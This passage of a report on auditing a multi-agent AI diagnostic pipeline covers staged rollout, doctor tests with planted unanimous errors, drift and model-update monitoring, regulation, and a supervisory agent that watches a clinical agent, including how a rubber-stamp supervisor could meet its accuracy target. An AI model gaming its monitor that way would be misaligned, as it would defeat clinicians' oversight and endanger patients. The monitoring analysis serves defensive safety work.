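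| Agweyu and colleagues | One model | 103 clinicians | Treatment failure, no significant difference |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One conversational agent | 100 patients | Satisfaction and final diagnosis, but not effect on health |

### From silent running to a controlled trial

A hospital can limit the risk to patients by introducing the pipeline in stages. Each stage has a matching reporting guideline, a checklist of what researchers must disclose. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) outlines three of them: DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation, including human factors and safety; SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols; and CONSORT-AI for trial results. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in healthcare, suits the silent stage. The stopping conditions below are invented examples for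 the pneumonia pipeline.

| Stage | Who sees the advice | Guideline | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Auditor only | TRIPOD-LLM | Severe errors exceed the signed pass mark |
| Supervised use | Treating doctor, with a second doctor checking before treatment | DECIDE-AI | The second doctor has to reverse one dangerous decision that followed the advice |
| Controlled trial | Doctors in one randomised group | SPIRIT-AI, then CONSORT-AI | An independent board finds more missed sepsis in that group |

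The match isn't strict, since Brodeur and colleagues used TRIPOD-LLM for a supervised study. Their safeguards are a good model for the middle stage. They began with ten patients, then paused recruitment while staff read every transcript. Throughout the study, a doctor watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, potentially harmful advice or a request from the patient. No one had to stop a conversation with any of the 100 patients, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such stops is about 3%.

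At the supervised stage, the auditor also records how long the doctor keeps the advice open, whether she opens the source record and what she does next. If a quarter of recommendations go unread, as in the AMIE surveys, the hospital should fix that before starting a trial.

The trial should randomise doctors, not patients, because a doctor who has learned from the advice will use that knowledge with her next patient. At Penda, the share of visits that first produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned from it. Software errors can still mix the two groups, as when a configuration error in the Penda trial briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult.

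Choosing the main outcome is difficult because some outcomes need far larger trials than others. With invented rates, a trial needs about 900 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unnecessary antibiotics from 20% to 15%, and about 28,000 per group for the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4.5%. Randomising doctors instead of patients raises both numbers, because one doctor's patients tend to receive similar care. If each doctor treats 30 patients and their results have a correlation of 0.02, the antibiotic trial needs about 1,400 patients per group instead of 900. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial in their clinics would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death.

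Most hospitals will therefore have to settle for treatment decisions as the main outcome. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) judged these decisions by a stronger method than reading notes. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site doctors, who examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

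### What to put on the screen

Zhu and colleagues propose showing clinicians the agents' conflicts, an idea that is still untested. They would also expose the whole reasoning process and have clinicians treat a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis to check. But a doctor has only about one minute, which isn't enough to read a whole trace. At 240 words a minute, a hypothetical 6,000-word trace would take 25 minutes.

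The screen therefore needs a selection with four kinds of information: the findings that support the advice, with links to the record; any agent's dissent; conflicts that the discussion left unresolved; and changes of answer between rounds, with the message that came just before each change. Ordinary software should make this selection from the saved first answers, because a synthesiser that overlooked a conflict will probably leave it out of its own summary too. For the man with heart failure, the screen might read:

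- Pneumonia or heart failure: unresolved.
- Ran out of diuretic a week ago (nurse's note). Missing from the agents' summary.
- X-ray: hazy area, right base. Only one of three specialist agents had the image.
- Blood test for heart strain: not done.

This takes about ten seconds to read. It leaves out the fact that no agent changed its answer, because "no changes" could easily look like further confirmation.

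Studies have tested only parts of such a display. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light and accuracy figure improved scores in a randomised trial. In the CORA study, citations were associated with better use of correct advice but worse resistance to wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is hard to check, which is a good reason to put the X-ray and the nurse's note one click away. None of these studies tested the display of dissent, conflict or changes between rounds.

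Penda's experience shows that the timing and frequency of alerts matter, although it was not a controlled comparison of displays. Clinicians used an earlier version, which required them to click a button, in only about 60% of visits. In early tests, the new version raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts if a system is too sensitive. Clinicians also found it awkward to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient. The pneumonia screen should probably interrupt the doctor only for a conflict that would change treatment, and show the rest quietly.

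A button that asks the agents to reconsider would add little protection. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", without giving new clinical information, led the models to change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They recommend that the clinician check the inputs, sources and omissions herself, and argue that she can do so only if her organisation gives her the information and time. Their framework is a proposal drawn from 21 sources, and nobody has yet validated it in clinics.

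### A test with planted unanimous errors

The auditor can test the doctors and the pneumonia pipeline's screen together before any patient is at risk. A hypothetical plan uses 48 junior and senior emergency doctors, probably from several hospitals, and 32 archived cases with settled diagnoses.

In eight of the cases, the patient had heart failure, not pneumonia, but all three specialist agents diagnosed pneumonia. The auditor takes these cases from the pipeline's traces, because real errors are likely to be more persuasive than ones she makes up. Each record must contain the fact that points to heart failure, such as the missed diuretic, because otherwise no doctor could be expected to reject the advice. In the other 24 cases, the pipeline's advice was right.

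Each doctor sees every case once, with eight cases in each of four conditions, two of them planted:

1. The record and X-ray, with no advice.
2. The same, plus the pipeline's diagnosis and treatment advice.
3. The same, plus "specialist agents in agreement 3 of 3".
4. The same, plus the lines about sources, omissions and who had the X-ray.

The auditor rotates the conditions so 12 doctors see each case in each condition. On the planted cases, the difference between the first two conditions measures automation bias. The third condition shows what the claim of agreement adds, which none of the trials above tested. The fourth shows whether the extra lines reverse these effects.

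The auditor tells the doctors that the advice may be wrong, but not how often. She puts no planted case among the first eight, because doctors in real use will be used to advice that is mostly right. Each doctor has one minute with the advice, then records a diagnosis, a treatment, any further tests and her confidence. The tests matter because false confirmation may affect which tests a doctor orders without changing her diagnosis. If fewer doctors order the blood test for heart strain when the screen adds "3 of 3", the claim of agreement has made them less careful.

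Each condition yields 96 decisions on planted cases, enough to detect a difference of roughly 20 percentage points. These decisions concern only eight patients, so the auditor should check that one unusual case doesn't account for the result. Wrong advice is also more common in the test than in practice (6 of the 24 recommendations each doctor sees), which could make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work.

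To apply the results to the department, the auditor weights them by how often the pipeline is right:

net effect = share of advice right × gain from right advice − share wrong × loss from wrong advice

Suppose correct advice raises the share of correct treatment decisions by 15 points and wrong unanimous advice lowers it by 30. If all the advice is unanimous and the pipeline is right in 84% of cases, the net effect is 0.84 × 15 − 0.16 × 30 = +7.8 points. For patients with heart failure, for whom the pipeline was right only 60% of the time, it is 0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 30 = −3 points. The pipeline would then improve doctors' treatment decisions on average but worsen them for patients with heart failure, so the hospital should not switch it on for that group.

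## Monitoring in use and repeating the audit after changes

Suppose the hospital fixes the problem with heart-failure patients and switches on the pneumonia pipeline. The audit describes the pipeline, patients and staff as they were during testing, and all three will change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch.

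### What changes after launch

Dolin and colleagues sort changes in the data into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning doesn't, for example when a department starts to see older patients. In label shift, the mix of diagnoses changes, as in flu season. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same findings changes, perhaps because of a new antibiotic guideline.

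A pipeline's accuracy can therefore fall even if nobody changes the software. In the invented test results, the pneumonia pipeline was right for 60% of patients with heart failure and 88% of the others. If the share of patients with heart failure rises from 15% to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 84% to about 80%.

Other changes come from the software. An update to the hospital's record system might move the medication list to a field that the intake agent doesn't read, or the developer might edit a prompt. The company that supplies the language model may also update it, and Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that customers may not always know when this happens. A model update can have a large effect. Cacioli (2026) cites a study in *Beyond the Mean* in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between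 March and June 2023.

### When the supplier updates the model

A new model version can score higher overall and still do worse on particular cases. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark questions, asking each model every question 50 times. Results got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions even when an update raised the total score. As with a repair, the new errors could include missed cases of sepsis.

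After a model update, the auditor has to rerun all the cases, even though retesting only those most likely to go wrong would save time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for simple warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the old and new versions' outputs, and found none that works everywhere.

Running each case once isn't enough. Cacioli put 2,000 exam questions to an older and a newer version of two small open models, ten times each. To separate real changes from noise, he borrowed a measure that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved:

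reliable change index = (share right with new version − share right with old version) ÷ standard error of the difference

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing a single run of each version missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it showed (25%) were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

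Some of the "reliable" changes may still be due to chance. For the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than random shuffling of the version labels could produce. Larger models may also be more stable than the ones tested.

### Full audit or repeat tests

A full audit after every small change would be too expensive, so the auditor also needs a smaller set of repeat tests. For the pneumonia pipeline, the set might have 150 cases, each run three times, and cover every numbered hazard and every severe error found so far. The newsletter *Version Drift* recommends matching the test to the change. The table gives one way to do this.

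| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New language model or model version behind any agent | Full audit |
| New agent, message route or voting rule | Full audit |
| New hospital, patient group or permitted output | Revised intended use, then full audit |
| Edited prompt for one agent | Repeat tests, plus the hand-offs that follow that agent |
| New guideline edition | Cases in which the right answer changes, with a new answer key |
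| New laboratory method or X-ray machine | Cases that use its results, including a check of units |
| Update to the record software | Comparison of source records with what each agent receives |
| New wording or layout on the screen | The test with doctors |
| New model behind the automated auditor | Comparison with clinicians' labels |

The last row matters because an update can also make an automated auditor misjudge cases it previously judged correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found this in models that grade search results. Without a new comparison, the hospital could mistake a change in the auditor for a change in the pipeline.

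If a change fails its repeat tests, the auditor moves to a full audit. She should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full audit, not with the one just before it. Otherwise, ten prompt edits could each make the pipeline slightly worse and still pass their tests.

To catch unannounced updates, the hospital can run about 30 fixed cases through the pipeline every night. Because the inputs never change, a lasting shift in the answers suggests that the software has changed. The hospital also needs to review live cases to detect changes in its patients, which the fixed cases can't reveal.

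### Two samples of live cases

Reviewers check two samples of the cases the pipeline has handled. Software picks the first at random, 50 cases a week. The second is targeted at cases in which the specialist agents disagreed, the doctor overrode the advice or the patient needed urgent treatment. Reviewers will probably find more errors per hour in the targeted sample, so it is a good way to learn how the pipeline fails.

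The targeted sample can't give the pipeline's overall error rate, because the targeting rules select cases for reasons connected with error. Suppose the pipeline handles 10,000 patients a year and 1,000 of them meet one of the rules. Severe errors occur in 55 of those 1,000 cases and in 45 of the other 9,000. The overall rate of severe errors is 1%, but the rate in the targeted sample is 5.5%.

No fixed correction can solve this. If doctors come to trust the pipeline and override it less often, fewer of its errors will enter the targeted sample, and the pipeline will seem to have improved. The targeted sample also tends to miss errors that all the agents share, as does a review of only the cases where the agents disagree.

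With random samples from both groups, the auditor can combine the results by weighting each group by its size:

overall rate = share targeted × rate in targeted cases + share not targeted × rate in other cases

In the example, this gives 0.10 × 5.5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1%.

Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend tracking how often doctors override the advice, how quickly they respond and where their disagreements cluster. These signals arrive early but are ambiguous. A fall in overrides could mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. The random sample helps to show which explanation is right.

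Reviewers can't rely on the final diagnosis in the record. If the doctor accepted the pipeline's suggestion of pneumonia, the discharge letter may repeat it, and the pipeline will seem to have been right. Clinicians reviewing the case should therefore judge the X-ray, the test results and the patient's later course before they see the pipeline's advice.

### How long it takes to notice a doubled error rate

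Suppose the pipeline passed its audit with a severe-error rate of 1%, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. The usual calculation treats the observed rate as following a normal distribution:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.842 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*)]²

Here *p₀* is 0.01 and *p₁* is 0.02. The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. The 0.842 sets the power, the chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled, at 80%. The test needs about 800 reviewed cases, or 16 weeks at 50 a week.

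The approximation is slightly optimistic for such small counts. In 800 cases, the auditor expects 8 severe errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If she raises the alarm at 13 errors, the power is 81% but the false-alarm rate is about 6%. If she waits for 14, the false-alarm rate drops to about 3% and the power to 73%.

In an emergency department with 10,000 patients a year, the pipeline would handle about 3,100 patients in sixteen weeks and make about 62 severe errors, 31 more than at the old rate. Patients with heart failure make up 15% of cases, so the random sample includes only seven or eight of them a week, and collecting 800 would take about two years. The hospital can speed this up by drawing extra random cases from that group.

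The calculation also assumes that the auditor tests once, after all 800 cases. If she tests every week at the 5% level and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The auditor keeps a running score, adding 0.693 for each severe error and subtracting 0.0102 for each case without one. These amounts come from taking the logarithm of each result's probability at a 2% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. She raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.77. If it falls to −1.56, she concludes that the rate is still about 1% and starts again from zero.

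Suppose the first 300 cases include 9 severe errors. The score is 9 × 0.693 − 291 × 0.0102 = 3.3, so the alarm comes within six weeks instead of after 16 weeks. If the true rate is 2%, the score takes an average of about 490 cases, or about ten weeks, to reach one of its limits. If the rate stays at 1%, the repeated restarts produce a false alarm about once every three years.

A hospital should respond to some failures without waiting for a statistical test. For example, if the software fails even once to copy a sepsis warning to the screen, the hospital should suspend the pipeline and find out why.

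### Alarm thresholds made for prediction models

Monitoring input data can give an earlier warning than monitoring performance because it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. STRAICS, an assurance framework proposed by Al-Horani and Tadesse, combines one measure of the inputs with several measures of performance.

| Measure | What it describes | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Change in the mix of inputs | Above 0.1, investigate; above 0.2, retrain |
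| Area under the curve | How well risk scores separate patients with and without a condition | Fall of more than 5% |
| Calibration slope | How well predicted risks match actual ones | Deviation of more than 20% |
| Brier score | Average squared error of predicted probabilities | Rise of more than 15% |
| Time since last training | Age of the model | Retrain every 6 to 12 months, with at least 5,000 patient encounters |

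A yellow alert means investigate, orange means recalibrate the model and red means return to the previous version. The stability index compares the share of patients in each group before and after:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the share of patients with heart failure doubles from 15% to 30%, the index is 0.15 × ln(0.30/0.15) − 0.15 × ln(0.70/0.85) = 0.13. That is high enough to justify an investigation, and accuracy would in fact have dropped by about four points. But if the supplier replaced the language model, the index would stay at zero because the mix of patients would not have changed.

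The index can also raise false alarms in small samples. If the auditor sorts 50 patients into ten age bands and compares them with a large earlier group, the index will average roughly 0.18 even if nothing has changed. A fixed threshold of 0.1 does not adjust for sample size.

Al-Horani and Tadesse say the thresholds are based on statistical process control, the methods factories use to spot production faults. They present no data showing that crossing a threshold predicts harm, and they tell hospitals to calibrate the thresholds locally. Dolin and colleagues offer a sounder method, in which the hospital decides how large a fall in performance it can accept, then tests whether the actual fall exceeds that limit, with a stated false-alarm rate. They, too, cover only prediction models and exclude language models.

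Most of the STRAICS measures don't fit the pneumonia pipeline. The curve, the slope and the Brier score all require a numerical risk for each patient, whereas the pipeline produces a ranked list and text. Its agents may give confidence scores, but nobody has shown that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. In addition, the hospital usually can't retrain a model that another company owns.

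Kellogg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Developers train a conventional prediction model on one population, so it tends to get worse as patients diverge from that population. A general language model has no such population, so it won't necessarily decline in the same way. Its behaviour may, however, differ unpredictably between groups of patients.

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring shared abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use the same model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Each task shows only a few cases of missing information, but the pooled cases reveal that the omissions occur when the input is too long. For the pneumonia pipeline, the auditor could pool omissions from the intake agent with those from the hospital's other summarising tools. Automated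 checks would screen the output, and people would review the flagged cases. They say the alarm thresholds still need defining.

A hospital can use results from silent running to set its own thresholds for investigation. Useful measures include the shares of intake summaries that omit a medication change, specialist agents that change their answer after reading their peers' messages, and cases with no response. For example, if the specialists were unanimous in 76% of cases during silent running, that share should stay between roughly 70% and 82% in a normal week of about 190 cases. A week at 90% would justify an investigation, since the cases may have been easier or the agents may have started to copy one another.

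### Agents that supervise other agents

A separate agent can also watch the pipeline and intervene. The largest such project in the sources here is ADVOCATE, a programme of ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. It aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that manages heart disease between appointments, including by changing prescriptions, and a supervisory agent that monitors it.

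ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the original call for proposals, sets out the supervisor's job. The supervisor assesses the risk, accuracy and uncertainty of each output, then lets it proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor can stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. It also keeps audit logs and sends de-identified patient data to regulators. The stated aim is to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve every output.

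ARPA-H has since chosen six teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health (2026), one of the winners, announced its award on 9 September.

| Task | Teams |
|---|---|
| Clinical agent for heart failure | Atman Health, Tempus AI, Updoc |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University |
| Testing in health systems | Duke University, Kaiser Permanente |

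Stanford plans a supervisor with three stages of increasing cost. The first filters out unusual outputs, the second applies fixed rules, and the third uses an agent that researches individual claims and records its reasons. Two of the clinical agents, Atman and Updoc, will also have their own limits. Atman's language model talks to patients and reads records, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions. Updoc will check every proposed action against rules written by clinicians.

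ADVOCATE has not yet reported results. In the original timetable, independent testing starts with simulated patients in month 9, and randomised comparisons with usual care start after month 24, which would be late 2028. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems, and DCRI, Duke's clinical research institute, plans to assess both the supervisor and the clinical agents. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, expects the supervisor to be the hardest part, according to BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026).

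Under the original call, the clinical agent's serious-error rate should be below 3% by month 24, and the supervisor should judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. But if 3% of outputs contain a serious error, a supervisor that approves everything is right 97% of the time and meets its target. The evaluators will therefore need separate limits for missed errors and false alarms.

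The supervisor's independence is also hard to guarantee. ARPA-H requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with the clinical agent. However, the call excludes building a new foundation model (the large general model beneath an agent) from scratch, so the two agents could run on the same foundation model, or on two that make the same mistakes.

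### Failures in use, incident reports and rollback

Much of the evidence of clinical AI failing in use concerns prediction models. Al-Horani and Tadesse cite long-term studies in which such models became less accurate although nobody had changed their code. Kellogg and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely adopted sepsis model and a commentary titled "The Epic sepsis model falls short". The language-model tool at Penda Health had more ordinary faults, such as too many red alerts. Comparable reports on multi-agent diagnostic pipelines are hard to find, perhaps only because few hospitals use them.

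An incident often starts with one patient. Suppose the man with heart failure goes home with antibiotics and no diuretic, and returns three days later, much more breathless. The doctor who sees him reports it, and the hospital then has several things to do:

1. Tell the patient and the clinicians treating him what happened.
2. Preserve the trace and the exact versions of the models, prompts and software.
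3. Decide whether to suspend the pipeline, for everyone or only for patients with heart failure.
4. Search earlier traces for other patients whose summary omitted a lapsed medicine, and contact those who may be at risk.
5. Report the incident to the developer, and to the medical-device regulator where its rules apply.
6. Add the case to the repeat tests.

The fourth step requires a complete trace, and it may reveal patients whose doctors never suspected an error. Other hospitals that use the same language model should also hear about the incident. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor shared models together, using a standard logging protocol such as MedLog, which records each use of clinical AI. Hospitals could do this without sharing patient data.

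In STRAICS, a red alert leads to a rollback to the previous version. For a pipeline, this means restoring the old prompts, software and language model together, which is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Rollback also can't help if a new guideline or a change in the patients caused the alert.

As a last resort, the hospital can switch the pipeline off, but this is safe only if doctors can still work well without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that reliance on language models can erode clinicians' skills and make a faulty system hard to remove, so they recommend regular practice without AI. The emergency department could switch the pipeline off for one planned shift a month. This would also test whether the advice disappears from every screen.

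## What regulators and hospitals ask for as evidence

The law requires much less evidence than a careful auditor would want, though how much less depends on the country and on what the software does. In the United States, a developer may not have to submit any evidence to the FDA if its software isn't legally a medical device.

### The four American criteria

In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets that exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, reproduces the text as the FDA corrected it on 29 January. Software stays outside device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

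1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
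4. It is meant to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria separate medical information, such as a radiologist's written report on an X-ray or a single blood pressure reading, from images and patterns, such as the X-ray itself or hourly oxygen readings. Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a ranked list of options but not a specific diagnosis or an instruction to treat.

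The fourth criterion is the part of the guidance that comes closest to addressing false consensus. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how they validated it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The agency reasons that this bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. In its view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the criterion.

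### What changed from 2022

The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated all such software as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for non-device software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes this software as potentially "non-device", but the guidance doesn't classify it that way. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA can withdraw its leniency. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

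The FDA has treated risk scores similarly. In 2022 it counted a risk score for a specific disease as a device output. It is now lenient about some of these scores, such as a long-range estimate of heart disease risk, but not about a prediction for the next 24 hours.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) presents the removal from the third criterion as a retreat and overlooks the move to the fourth. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, as it did before. Developers may now give less technical detail, since the FDA wants them to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the doctor.

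The FDA made these changes without a public comment period. Its commissioner presented them as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods a developer might describe.

### The pneumonia pipeline with and without its X-ray

The table applies the criteria to three versions of the pneumonia pipeline. The last column is an interpretation of the guidance, not an FDA decision.

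| Version | Criteria 1 and 2: inputs | Criterion 3: type of advice | Criterion 4: independent review | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed, with the X-ray | Fails | "Start antibiotics" fails | Probably fails, because the decision is urgent | Device |
| Radiologist's report instead of the X-ray, in the emergency department | Meets | Ranked list meets, sepsis warning fails | Probably fails, because the decision is urgent | Device |
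| Radiologist's report, in a clinic for non-urgent coughs, with a ranked list and no sepsis warning | Meets | Meets | Meets if the screen shows sources and gaps | Outside device rules |

The system in the first case is a device because it analyzes an X-ray, and one of the FDA's examples of a device is software that lists possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. Reviewing the radiology agent alone would miss the later steps in which its mistakes spread to the other agents. The developer might still argue that only the radiology agent is a device, since the FDA has a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions.

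Removing the X-ray helps the developer less than it might expect. The FDA is lenient toward software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It is also lenient toward software that gives a single diagnosis, but only if the alternatives are highly improbable. Heart failure is quite likely in the man who ran out of his diuretic, so "probable pneumonia, start antibiotics" wouldn't qualify.

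The FDA considers software a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a professional. The sepsis warning that the hospital added as a safeguard would therefore bring the text-only version under device rules on its own. A developer that wanted to avoid review could delete the warning, which would make the pipeline less safe.

Even the clinic version should have to show more than "3 of 3". The FDA says recommendations should rest on inputs that don't omit material information, and a summary that leaves out the missed diuretic doesn't meet that standard. A screen that lists the omission and shows which agents had the X-ray report would come closer. But the guidance doesn't cover agreement among agents, so a developer could easily present it as part of the basis for the advice.

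### What the FDA asks of a device

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of low- or moderate-risk product can use the De Novo route. High-risk products need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. A five-agent diagnostic pipeline has no obvious predecessor, so a 510(k) would be difficult.

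Few precedents exist. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from Updoc, one of the ADVOCATE teams, that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. The product uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the clinical decisions, which may be why the two sources disagree. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that two tools that draft chest X-ray findings, from Cognita and Aidoc, received "breakthrough" status this year. Their task resembles the radiology agent's, but the status only speeds up development and review and does not authorize sale.

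For later updates, a developer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the effect on risk. If a change fits the plan and passes the tests, the developer can release it without a new submission. For the pneumonia pipeline, a hypothetical plan might let the developer replace the internal-medicine agent's language model if the whole pipeline passes on 1,000 new cases and contagion stays below 0.05. The plan couldn't be used to add pregnant patients, because that would change the intended use.

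This kind of plan works best for changes the developer controls, so Innolitics advises developers to negotiate with the model's supplier for fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

Developers also lost a common template for clinical evidence on 7 January 2026, when the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The guidance called for evidence that the software's output has a valid link to the condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, wrote that the withdrawal appears to fit the FDA's looser approach to digital health. In *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, techinhsr complains that the FDA neither consulted the public nor published a replacement.

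Developers are still legally required to show that a device is safe and effective, but the withdrawal gives each of them more freedom to decide what that means for its product. Three weeks after the withdrawal, the FDA's decision support guidance still referred readers to the withdrawn document.

### The FDA's questions about generative and agentic devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change, but its 26 questions show what kind of evidence the FDA may ask for later.

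The paper grades risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause. The pneumonia pipeline would sit in the middle of the independence scale, because "start antibiotics" directs a doctor's action but doesn't carry it out. It would sit near the top of the harm scale, because a missed case of sepsis can kill.

Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks. They include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, gathering information without settling on a diagnosis too early, and giving stable answers when the wording changes. The one "agentic" element covers safe planning, recognising tool errors and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions. Several of these tests could catch a wrong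 answer that all the agents agree on, but in Innolitics' summary none measures whether one agent misled another.

Confirmation could involve past patient records, silent running, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective study. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

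The FDA wants the developer to test the final product, not just the language model inside it. This is sensible for a pipeline because five reliable calls to a model can still combine into a bad recommendation. Model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for developers to cite. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports no separate framework for agents, only a question about whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

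The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq. That could take a while, as Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years after the plan.

### The European Union

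Two European laws apply together. The first, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software belongs to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. Europe has no close equivalent of the American exclusion, so the pneumonia pipeline would still be regulated as a device if it used a written report instead of the X-ray.

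The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The developer can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the notified body can check compliance with both in one procedure.

Three of the Act's requirements matter most for a pipeline:

- Records: the system must log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Developers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
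- Human oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
- Robustness: the system must cope as well as possible with errors inside it or in its surroundings, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

Of the requirements in these laws, the Act's robustness requirement probably comes closest to addressing false consensus. A notified body could reasonably interpret it as grounds to ask for contagion tests, but the Act doesn't mention them. It also doesn't require the logs to contain each agent's first answer.

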